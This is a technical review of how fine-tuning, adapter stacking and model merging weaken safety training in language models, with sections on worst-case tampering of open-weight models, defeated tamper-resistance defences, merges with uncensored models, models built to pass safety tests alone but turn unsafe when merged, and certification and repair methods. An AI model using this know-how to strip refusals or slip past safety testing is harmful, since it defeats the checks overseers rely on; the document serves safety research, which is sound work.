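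Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B, a model that accepts images, on racist stereotypes about photographs of faces, then asked it ordinary questions about unrelated images. They drew three responses to each question, and a judge model scored the worst from 0 (aligned) to 100. The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 after training, and it reached 41.2 on text-only questions. With the smallest adapter, the image score was 39.1 but the text score was only 1.2, so a test without images would have missed the problem. The paper also reports that making just 10% of the training data harmful raised the image score to 39.12. But it gives the same figure, with the same margin of error, for the smallest adapter trained entirely on harmful data, so one of the two may be a mistake.

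### The worst case for open weights

These experiments each tried a few training set-ups, but anyone who downloads a model can try many and keep the most harmful result. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) imitates this with an automated search over nine kinds of modification, including fine-tuning on harmless data, applied to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its harm score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its response is. It counts only modified models that keep at least 90% of their original score on a test of general ability, since a model that has lost most of its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

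For every model, at least one modification produced a harm score above 0.74. Worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90 for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence. In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no more resistant, with Qwen3-32B reaching 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93. Harmless fine-tuning had a much weaker effect. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious modifications. Even 0.35 is not typical of ordinary use, because the search kept the most harmful set-up it found.

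Attackers can overcome the existing defences for open-weight models. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist modification. One of these defences, CRL, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average after malicious modifications. Another, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model's score on a general ability test had already dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

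Some defences raise the effort an attacker needs. When Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, Qwen3-8B's harm score after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of the two defences they tuned this way brought the score below 0.82.

### Conflicting gradients

One explanation for the damage from harmless data is that a few of the examples push the weights in an unsafe direction. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss on an example z, which is minus the log-probability of its response. Training on z changes the weights by a small step against the gradient of this loss:

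θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(z; θ),

where η is the size of the step. For a small step, the loss on another example z′ changes by approximately its own gradient times the change in the weights, so

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η × ∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θ).

Suppose z is a harmless example and z′ is a harmful request with a harmful answer. If their gradients point in similar directions, the right-hand side is positive, and training on z makes the harmful answer more likely. If the gradients are perpendicular, the step has no first-order effect on the likelihood of the harmful answer.

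If this is the main cause, removing the conflicting examples should preserve refusals. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) ranked harmless Alpaca examples by their gradients and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 at a time. The model gave harmful responses to 66.5% of test prompts after training on the top-ranked examples, 13.0% after random examples, and 3.8% after the bottom-ranked ones.

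That ranking used each example's similarity to refusals as well as to harmful answers. When He, Xia and Henderson used only similarity to harmful answers, the bottom-ranked examples gave a rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% for the top-ranked ones. The formula describes a single small step on one example, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of a whole training run.

### Curvature

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a reason why fine-tuning might weaken refusals even when there is no conflict at the start. They measure the loss of alignment as the average KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, over prompts that call for a particular skill, such as refusing. This loss is zero before fine-tuning and can't be negative, so its slope at that point is zero and the first term that matters is quadratic:

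alignment loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a small change in the weights, in any given direction, alters the model's output probabilities. The theory then requires three conditions:

1. **Concentrated sensitivity.** F is large in a few directions and close to zero in all the others.
2. **A harmless start.** The fine-tuning gradient g has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
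3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns so that training begins to push them along the sensitive directions.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose x matters only for the new task, y matters only for refusals, and both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −x − cxy, where c is a positive constant. Its gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so training initially changes only x. Gradient descent increases x at a rate of 1 + cy and y at a rate of cx. After a short time t, x is about t, so y has been growing at a rate of about ct and has reached about ct²/2. An alignment loss of ½λy², where λ is the sensitivity to y, is then about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

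The general derivation follows the same steps. The weights change at a rate of −g. That rate itself changes as the weights move, and its own rate of change is ∇g · g, where the matrix ∇g describes how the gradient varies with each weight. After a short time,

Δθ ≈ −t g + ½ t² (∇g · g).

By the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. The third condition says that ∇g · g has a size of at least γ in those directions, after weighting by the square root of F. The weighted displacement is therefore at least about γt²/2. The alignment loss is half the square of this, or

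alignment loss ≳ γ²t⁴/8.

In the two-weight example, γ is c√λ. If the second condition fails and there is a conflict from the start, the displacement grows in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t².

Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as inevitable under these three conditions, but the fourth-power law also requires the terms left out of the quadratic formula to be negligible. Those terms are of the order of the cube of the displacement. Since the total displacement grows in proportion to t, they could be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. Any small conflict left at the start must also be negligible, because its effect grows in proportion to t and initially outweighs a displacement that grows with t².

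Their experiments support part of the theory. In the models they tested, sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, as the first condition requires. They also calculated an overlap score, which applies the quadratic formula to the finished update. After full fine-tuning, the score separated most harmful datasets from the harmless ones, but for adapters it did not track harm clearly. In the main experiments, they did not measure curvature coupling or test the fourth-power law.

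Some fine-tuning did no measurable harm. On Springer and colleagues' five-point scale, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 with adapters trained on two of the three harmless datasets, although they conclude that all fine-tuning made their models more harmful.

### A model that still represents harm

Guo and colleagues propose that the fine-tuned model still represents a harmful request as harmful, but that its last layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing. If they are right, signs of refusal should survive inside the model, and refusal should be easy to restore.

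The first test applies the model's output step to the activations of each earlier layer, to see which words the model would produce if it stopped there. In the safety-trained model, the scores of refusal words overtake those of compliance words in the late layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rise through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rise earlier and end up higher.

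The second test copies activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the response begins. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. Hardly any computation remains after that layer, so copying its activations should transfer almost all of the difference wherever the damage lies, which makes this figure weaker evidence than it looks. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative. The fine-tuned model's later layers evidently overrode much of the signal to refuse.

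Third, refusals were easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the harmful-response rate back to 0%. Without any retraining, starting each response with a fixed apology cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. But in the ALIGNBEAM tests described earlier, a fixed refusal phrase also worked very well on a Llama model that had never had safety training, so the apology result doesn't show that any safety training survived fine-tuning.

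The audio experiments only loosely fit this explanation. Roh and colleagues kept each model's sound encoder fixed, so the language model received the same information about a harmful request before and after fine-tuning. An internal signal associated with refusal weakened in the late layers, and a written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought harmful responses to AdvBench close to zero. They conclude that the models still detect harm. But the fixed encoder ensures only that the information is available, and the language model may no longer recognise it as harmful. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the refusal signal is also uncertain because they defined it by comparing 519 refusals with a single harmful response.

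### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct test is to fine-tune on harmless examples with little gradient conflict. If conflict is the main cause, refusals should survive, but under the other two explanations they could still be lost. Guo and colleagues ran this test on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With one ranking method, low-conflict examples led to harmful response rates of 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. They conclude that conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

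However, as they describe it, this ranking uses only similarity to harmful examples, a criterion that failed to identify safe data for He, Xia and Henderson. The conclusion is more convincing because a second ranking method gave rates of 62% to 71%, and in one of the three versions the low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones. Even so, He, Xia and Henderson achieved 3.8% on an older model, so the choice of data can matter a great deal.

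The curvature and routing explanations are harder to compare because their supporters disagree about what safety training does. Springer and colleagues say safety lies in directions of sharp curvature. Guo and colleagues find that safety training makes the model's refusals about a hundred times less sensitive to changes in most layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the sensitivity of refusals rises 11-fold in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

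The way Guo and colleagues measure sensitivity could explain some of this pattern. They use the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which shrinks towards zero as the refusal becomes certain. A model that almost always refuses will therefore appear insensitive, then appear sensitive again once it stops refusing. The increase in measured sensitivity could result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it.

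Measuring the alignment loss at many points early in training could settle part of the dispute by testing the fourth-power law. On a log-log plot, the loss would follow a line with a slope of 4 if curvature coupling acts alone, or 2 if a conflict is present from the start. The routing explanation doesn't imply a particular slope, and both mechanisms could contribute to the same failure.

The answer may also depend on the fine-tuning data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learns from harmful examples, the internal directions associated with refusal shift, whereas in a pure routing failure they would stay in place and only be used less. Guo and colleagues used harmless data, so the two findings are compatible if harmful data does deeper damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists further possibilities, including that safety training mainly affects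 the first few tokens of a response, which would help explain why a fixed apology works so well.

### Do these results apply to deployed models?

These findings apply fairly directly to open-weight models. Whoever downloads the weights controls any further training and can run the resulting model without filters. Methods that protect refusals during fine-tuning or repair them afterwards work only if that person chooses to use them.

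Some companies instead let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. Stanford HAI (2024) warned that this brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. But the company can screen the training data, test the new model and filter its outputs. The 2026 experiments used open models without these protections, so they don't estimate how often users of a commercial service would encounter harmful responses.

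Screening can catch openly harmful training examples, although OpenAI's checks in 2023 did not stop Qi and colleagues' harmful training sets. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17% of the instructions in one set, but GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave every example in that set the highest harm score, so better screening was already possible. This kind of screening doesn't work on harmless data, which contains nothing objectionable. A company could look for harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, but the audio results suggest that this would protect only some models.

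Testing the model after fine-tuning can reveal accidental damage, whatever the cause. It is less reliable against a malicious customer, because Qi and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned model can pass a safety test and still be unsafe.

An output filter has the advantage that fine-tuning the model doesn't change it, but more harmful responses will still get past the filter if the model produces more of them. With the released Llama model, a filter that blocked 95% of harmful responses would let one through for 0.3% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning, and for 3.8% after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

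## What happens to safety when adapters are stacked or models merged?

Developers who stack adapters or merge models combine several fine-tuning updates, often from different sources, into a model that nobody has tested. Testing each part separately for safety reveals little about the combined model, because the effect of each update depends on the others. In experiments, merging has weakened safety training and caused one safety skill to overwrite another, although some merges did little harm.

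### Adding and averaging weights

Suppose several developers fine-tune the same starting model, with weights θ₀, and obtain models with weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Weight averaging gives

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …,

where the w's sum to 1. Task arithmetic works with the changes instead. The task vector τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ contains everything that fine-tuning changed in model i, and the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …,

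with coefficients λ that the developer chooses. If the coefficients sum to 1, this is the same as weight averaging. An equal average of two models therefore applies each update at half strength, whereas task arithmetic with coefficients of 1 applies both in full.

With LoRA adapters, the update to each layer is a product of two thin matrices, so the merged layer has weights

W = W₀ + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂ + ….

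Developers have to add the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, not the separate matrices. Expanding (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) also gives B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither adapter learned.

Several popular methods modify these formulas. TIES drops the smallest changes and, where some models raise a weight and others lower it, picks one direction. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. SLERP moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line.

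Merging works at all largely because the models share a starting point, according to Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance, so the models stay in the same region of low loss. For an equal average of two models, they give the bound

ℓ(average) ≤ ½(ℓ(θ₁) + ℓ(θ₂)) + (S/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where ℓ is the loss, S limits how sharply it curves, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. The same inequality holds for any smooth measure of harm, so the average of two safe models is nearly as safe as they are if the models are close enough together. But S is hard to calculate for a large network, and the added term means that the bound can't preserve a hard constraint.

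### Two safe updates that are unsafe together

A neural network passes its input through one layer after another, so weights in different layers multiply each other. The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, u and v, and turns an input of 1 into the score uv. Suppose the response is harmful if the score exceeds 3.5.

| | u | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
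| First update only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second update only | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both updates | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each update alone raises the score by 1. Both together give a score of 4 because (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab, and the ab term appears only when both updates are present. If the effects only added up, the score would be 3, which is still harmless.

Averaging the two updated models would be safe here, since it gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. But averaging can also fail. A model with weights 4 and 0.5 has a score of 2, and so does one with weights 0.5 and 4. Their average has two weights of 2.25 and a score of about 5.06. This is the maximum the bound above allows, since S is 1 and the squared distance is 24.5, giving a limit of 2 + 24.5/8.

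For any smooth measure of harm f and any two updates a and b,

f(θ₀ + a + b) = f(θ₀ + a) + f(θ₀ + b) − f(θ₀) + I.

For small updates, the interaction I is approximately aᵀHb, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. If f were linear in the weights, the interaction would be zero, and a developer could predict the harm of the combined updates by testing each one separately. In a neural network, the interaction can be large even if the updates are perpendicular. The updates in the table change different weights but still interact.

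### Merging with an unsafe model

In an early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular methods for merging language models and found that they passed on misalignment along with expertise.

Later work shows that the damage depends on the models. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged each of three safety-trained models with a harmless mathematics adapter and, separately, with an "uncensored" version of the same model, with its refusals removed. They used four merging methods and five coefficients, producing 120 merged models, and gave each one 400 harmful prompts.

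Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses to 20% of the prompts and Llama-3.1-8B to 17%. Adding the uncensored model raised these rates to as high as 61% and 54%. Adding the mathematics adapter lowered them to as low as 9% and 7%, but this was mostly an artefact of how the judge models scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral-7B started at 48%, and adding either one raised its rate to between 51% and 65%. The choice of merging method made little difference, as rates under the four methods were within 3.5 percentage points of each other.

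Good results on fixed prompts did not predict resistance to attack. With the mathematics adapter, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest rate on fixed prompts of the six models in a wider comparison, at 2%. Under attack, its rate was 60%, while Phi-4-mini's stayed at 14%. Gemma's rate under attack was 64% before merging, so the merge did not introduce this weakness.

### Is a merge at least as safe as its pretrained parent?

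Some developers merge a model with an earlier version of itself. Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and usually includes safety training, but it also tends to make the model overconfident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found that moving the tuned model's weights part of the way back towards the pretrained model's weights reduced this overconfidence and sometimes made the merged model more accurate than either of the original two.

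They also measured safety with ToxiGen, which tests for toxicity (higher scores are safer), and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge (lower scores are safer). The table shows some of their results for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Weight on the instruction-tuned model | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
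| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Most of the loss occurs in the first step away from the instruction-tuned model. With a weight of 0.1 on the pretrained model, Gemma loses about two thirds of the reduction in toxicity from instruction tuning, and Qwen loses all of it. Gemma's instruction-following score falls only from 77% to 76%, so a developer who checked only that score would notice nothing wrong.

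Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that any such merge is at least as safe as the pretrained model, but their own results contradict this. All nine Qwen merges score between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the pretrained model's 60.3. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, all nine Gemma merges score between 57.2 and 58.8, above both parents. The differences are small, at most 2.6 points, and some may be noise. But one would expect a method that improves accuracy to raise WMDP scores, because a merge that increases general knowledge can also increase hazardous knowledge. At a weight of 0.5, the Gemma merge also beats both parents on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, with 44% compared with 42% and 40%.

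The argument that a merge adds no new risk because the pretrained model is already public fails if the merge is more dangerous than that model. The pretrained Gemma follows instructions only 19% of the time, which makes it a poor assistant even for harmful purposes. A merge that follows 76% of instructions but has lost much of its safety training could be more dangerous than either parent. Neither ToxiGen nor WMDP would show this, because neither measures how often a model carries out harmful requests.

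### When one safety skill overwrites another

Merging two models that both have safety training can also go wrong. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Gemma-3-1B to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and another to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They then merged the two with equal weights.

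| Model | Harm level correct | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged by SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merged by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged by DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

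Refusal survived every merge, but the models nearly lost the ability to rate harm. A moderation service that relied on the ratings would stop working, even though the refusal rate looked good. The merged models may still recognise harm to some extent, because their scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common levels, which suggests that they often failed to give a rating.

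The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not simply cancel out. Choudhary and colleagues blame the vectors' unequal sizes. The refusal vector was four to five times as large in every layer, probably because its training set had about 262,000 examples and the other vector's had 9,000. TIES favours large changes, and where the two vectors' changes had opposite directions, it kept the refusal vector's direction 73.5% of the time.

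To test this explanation, they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples. With DARE and TIES, the merged model's rating accuracy rose to 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. With the other three methods, accuracy was still at most 10.5%. Size therefore explains only part of the result. Averaging also halves the rating update, which may leave it too small to produce the skill even without interference from the other model. Applying half of the rating update alone would show how much this matters. The experiment covers only one small model and one pair of skills.

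### The return of a suppressed behaviour

If training has suppressed a behaviour without removing the ability behind it, a merge can bring the behaviour back. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, trained two adapters for Qwen3-14B. One continued the model's pretraining on medical text. The other taught it to follow instructions, including instructions to give only the final answer and leave out its reasoning. The merged weights were

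W = W₀ + αΔW_medical + (1 − α)ΔW_instructions.

As α increased, the model began to write out its reasoning again, even when the prompt prohibited it. This is harmless in itself, but harmful responses could return in the same way.

The paper reports that merging increases the behaviour by a factor of 3 to 15, but this figure compares the medical adapter alone (α = 1) with the instruction adapter alone (α = 0), neither of which is a mixture. The formula also weakens the instruction adapter whenever it strengthens the medical one, so the behaviour might return only because less of the suppressing update remains. Keeping the instruction adapter at full strength while adding the medical one would separate this effect from an interaction between the adapters.

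Merging does not always make safety worse. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared merging models with training a single model on mixed data as ways to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Their own merging method did 2% to 5% better than mixing the data. Each model they merged had been trained for one of these aims, which is a more favourable case than adding an unsafe model. Even so, noise from the separate training runs accumulated as they merged more models.

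### Predicting which adapters combine well

A reliable way to predict conflicts would save developers from testing every merge. Ma and colleagues tried a measure that needs only the weights. They compared a safety-trained model with a version modified to stop refusing, and used the difference to identify the directions in weight space most closely linked to refusal. They calculated how much of each new task vector lay in those directions.

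The overlap was about 99% for the uncensored models in their main experiments and about 0.1% for mathematics and programming adapters. The high figure is unsurprising, because the directions were derived from those same uncensored models. Some other dangerous additions had low overlap. An adapter trained on general instructions had an overlap of 3.4%, but it raised Qwen's rate of harmful responses from 20% to 28%. A model that had lost its refusals through a different kind of training had an overlap of 0.1%, and merging it raised the rate to 47%. A high overlap is therefore a useful warning, but the measure can't be used as evidence that an addition is safe.

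Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, propose a broader test called MergeProbe. It predicts retention, the share of an adapter's benefit that survives a merge:

retention = (merged score − starting score) / (score with the adapter alone − starting score).

If the starting model refuses 30% of harmful prompts, a safety adapter raises this to 90%, and the merged model refuses 60%, retention is 50%. MergeProbe makes its prediction after the first 10% of an adapter's training by comparing the adapters' weight changes, their gradients and their effects on the model's internal activity. Depending on the prediction, it merges the adapters, changes their coefficients, removes the conflicting parts or keeps the adapters separate.

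In the paper, MergeProbe retains 89% of the safety adapter's benefit when merging five adapters, compared with 58% for simple averaging. But these numbers come from a simulator and small pilot runs. The simulator generates artificial updates with a chosen amount of overlap, so it can show that the method works if conflicts arise as its designers assume, but not that real adapters conflict that way.

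MergeProbe also makes a prediction for the whole set of adapters, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict among three. If the earlier example had a third layer with weight w, the score would be uvw. When three updates each double a different weight, any one gives a score of 2 and any two give 4, but all three give 8, which exceeds the limit of 5.

### Switching on a safety adapter by risk

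Developers can also leave a safety adapter off until a prompt seems risky. In *CLEAR* (2026), a small network called a gate reads the model's internal activity as it processes the prompt and produces a risk score g between 0 and 1. Each adapted layer then computes

h′ = (W + gΔW)h,

where h is the layer's input and ΔW is the safety adapter's update. At g = 0 the original model answers, and at g = 1 the adapter has its full effect. The system calculates g once, before the response begins, and keeps it fixed until the end.

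The table compares this system with an adapter that is always on, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| | No adapter | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses (HarmBench) | 32.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 2.8% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.1% | 66.7% | 73.5% |

The gate preserved most of the model's mathematical ability with almost no loss of safety. On Gemma-2-2B, it also reduced harmful responses to zero, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4.8% to 9.6%, compared with 4.4% for the always-on adapter.

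As *CLEAR* acknowledges, a harmful prompt with a low risk score bypasses the adapter. Only the original model's protections then apply. Because g stays fixed, the adapter's influence also can't increase if a conversation that looked harmless produces a harmful answer. Each intermediate value of g produces a different model, so tests at 0 and 1 are weak evidence of how the system behaves at 0.9, as the toxicity scores in the sweep between pretrained and instruction-tuned weights show.

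Loading a second adapter for another task would change the layer to (W + gΔW + ΔW_task)h. The new adapter could interact with the safety adapter and would also alter the internal activity that the gate reads, so the developer would have to retest both the gate and the combined model.

### The number of combinations

If an operator can switch each of n adapters on or off, there are 2ⁿ possible models, including the one with no adapters. Ten adapters give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. For twenty adapters, testing only the model with none, each adapter alone and each pair would reduce the number to 211, but it would miss conflicts like the one among three updates. If each adapter can also run at any of five strengths, ten adapters give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations.

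Running the 400 prompts of Ma and colleagues on every on-or-off combination of ten adapters would require about 410,000 responses. An automated system could manage that, but twenty adapters would require about 420 million. Using fewer prompts per combination would reduce the total but miss more of the unsafe combinations. If 100 of the 1,024 combinations each had a 1% risk of failure per prompt, like Model 1 in the first example, about 37 of them would pass a test of 100 independent prompts.

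Testing a random sample of combinations can estimate how common unsafe ones are, but it can't rule out a rare one. Unsafe combinations can also be created deliberately. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that researchers have built models that pass safety tests alone but become unsafe once merged.

An operator can avoid most of this work by allowing only a short list of tested combinations. The operator could instead load at most one adapter at a time, which leaves n + 1 models to test instead of 2ⁿ. But changing adapters mid-conversation brings back the risks of switching between policies.

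## Can safety be certified or restored after a change of weights?

The experiments on fine-tuning and merging tested models one at a time. Developers could avoid much of that testing with a proof that every model in some region of weight space is acceptable, because the proof would cover any update that ended inside the region. Researchers have computed such regions for small networks and for the last layer of larger ones, but not for a whole language model. Language model developers can instead use repair methods, which often restore refusals but come with no guarantee.

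### A region where every model passes

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start from a score φ for which lower is better, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They call an update method δ-safe if, whatever dataset someone trains on, the updated model's average score on the original task is at most δ:

E[φ(θ + update)] ≤ δ.

The new dataset may be adversarial, so the definition does not guarantee any performance on the new task. A method that never changes the weights is δ-safe if the starting model meets the limit.

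A locally invariant domain is a connected region of weight space that contains the starting model, and every model in the region meets the limit. Any training method becomes δ-safe if the developer moves the trained model to a point inside the region, and the proof doesn't depend on the training data or algorithm. A larger region usually leaves the model more room to learn.

Finding the largest safe region is intractable if the region can have any shape, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mainly use boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit. For example, the two-weight model from the previous section has a score of uv, both weights start at 1, and a score above 3.5 is harmful. If each weight may move by up to 0.87, the highest possible score is 1.87 × 1.87, or just under 3.5, so every model in the box is safe. The two updates that were harmful together each raised one weight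 to 2. Clamping, which moves any weight outside its limits to the nearest limit, reduces both weights to 1.87, so the combined model is safe.

For larger networks, the worst case is harder to find. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which takes one input and calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the first layer could have under any weights in the box. It uses those ranges to calculate the ranges for the next layer, and repeats this up to the output. It then assumes that the right answer gets its lowest possible score and every other answer gets its highest. If the right answer still scores highest, every model in the box gets that input right. The ranges are never too narrow, but they are often too wide, because the method treats related quantities as independent. For example, if a value a is between 0 and 1, the method puts a − a between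 −1 and 1, although it is always 0.

To find a large box, an algorithm looks for the limits that maximise

size of box + λ × (δ − worst-case score).

The search alternates between adjusting the limits and adjusting λ, which rises whenever the worst-case score exceeds δ. It has to use a smooth approximation of accuracy, so a final check recalculates the certificate using accuracy itself. A smaller box can leave more room for the next task. In one run, the box kept growing for 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes and later choose the one that suits the new task best.

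### From a sample to a guarantee

The definition concerns the average over all inputs, but a developer has only a sample. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee with confidence 1 − β if the worst-case average on N independent examples is at most

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N).

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so certifying an error rate of at most 10% requires a worst-case rate of at most 6.1% on the sample. The examples must be different from those used to train the model or choose the box. A developer who saves twenty boxes and picks one later should divide β by twenty, because each certificate has its own chance of being wrong.

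Hoeffding's inequality requires many more examples than necessary when failures are rare. Using it to certify an error rate of 1% would take about 15,000 examples, even if no model in the box could fail on any of them. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes needs only about 300 in that case.

If a model has to meet several requirements, the developer can compute a box for each and use their intersection. For example, if one requirement lets a weight move between −0.3 and 0.8 from its starting value and another lets it move between −0.5 and 0.2, the intersection allows −0.3 to 0.2. Two shields can leave a robot with no permitted action, but boxes around the same model always overlap because each contains that model. The overlap may still be so small that the model can hardly learn anything new.

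### Small networks and final layers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified only one network in full. It has two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, and it learned to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time. For photographs, they used the larger network ResNet18 but updated only its final classifier after the first task. For text, they trained linear classifiers on the fixed outputs of language models to detect hate speech, first in one dataset and then in five others. They ran a similar test on the sentiment of reviews in several languages.

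The certificates guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the original task, though less than the models achieved. Performance on the new tasks sometimes suffered. In the hardest digit test, where the network had to learn a second pair of digits without forgetting the first, it reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair with an ordinary box. Keeping the most important 5% of the weights fixed raised this to 39%. With a box designed using examples from the second pair, accuracy was 73%, although results varied widely between runs. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 without a certificate.

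The method is hard to scale because the ranges widen with every layer. In a deep network, the algorithm may have to hold the early layers almost constant and let only the last ones vary freely. None of the experiments certified a language model's refusals. A certificate of this kind also limits only an average, so it could not establish a hard constraint.

### Averaging certified models and adding their updates

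A box is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its points, so averaging the weights of models in the same certified box gives another certified model. In the earlier example, two safe models with weights (4, 0.5) and (0.5, 4) had an unsafe average. No certificate could cover both, because any box containing them also contains (4, 4), which has an unsafe score of 16. The average of models from two different certified boxes can also lie outside both boxes.

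Adding updates can take a model outside the box. Suppose each weight may move by at most 1 from its starting value, and two developers each raise the same weight by 0.7. Both models are inside the box, and so is their average, but the sum of the updates is 1.4. Halving each developer's allowance repairs this, since two updates of at most 0.5 can't add up to more than 1. More generally, if u₁ and u₂ are updates that each stay in the box, then

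θ₀ + λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂

is also in the box whenever the coefficients are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. Some merging methods break this condition even with a single update. If DARE drops half the changes and doubles the rest, a change of 0.7 becomes 1.4.

Dividing the allowance also removes the need to test every combination of adapters. If twenty adapters each use at most a twentieth of every weight's range, all of their more than one million on-and-off combinations stay in the box, and one certificate covers them. However, each adapter can then change the weights very little. Adapters that change different weights can each use the full range, because the certificate already accounts for interactions between weights.

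With a LoRA adapter, clamping the entries of BA one by one usually produces a matrix that no longer has low rank. Scaling the whole adapter down until its largest entry is within bounds preserves the rank but weakens the adapter everywhere.

### Repairing an adapter after training

Without a certified region, developers can try to remove the harmful part of an update. *Safe LoRA* (2024) does this by comparing an aligned model with the pretrained model from which it came. For each layer, it calculates

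V = W_aligned − W_base and C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖.

Multiplying an adapter's update ΔW by C mostly keeps the directions that alignment training changed a lot. If the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW is low enough, CΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise the layer stays as it is. The method needs no data or training. C is not strictly a projection, because it also rescales what it keeps, but it takes a few milliseconds to compute, compared with about two seconds for the exact formula.

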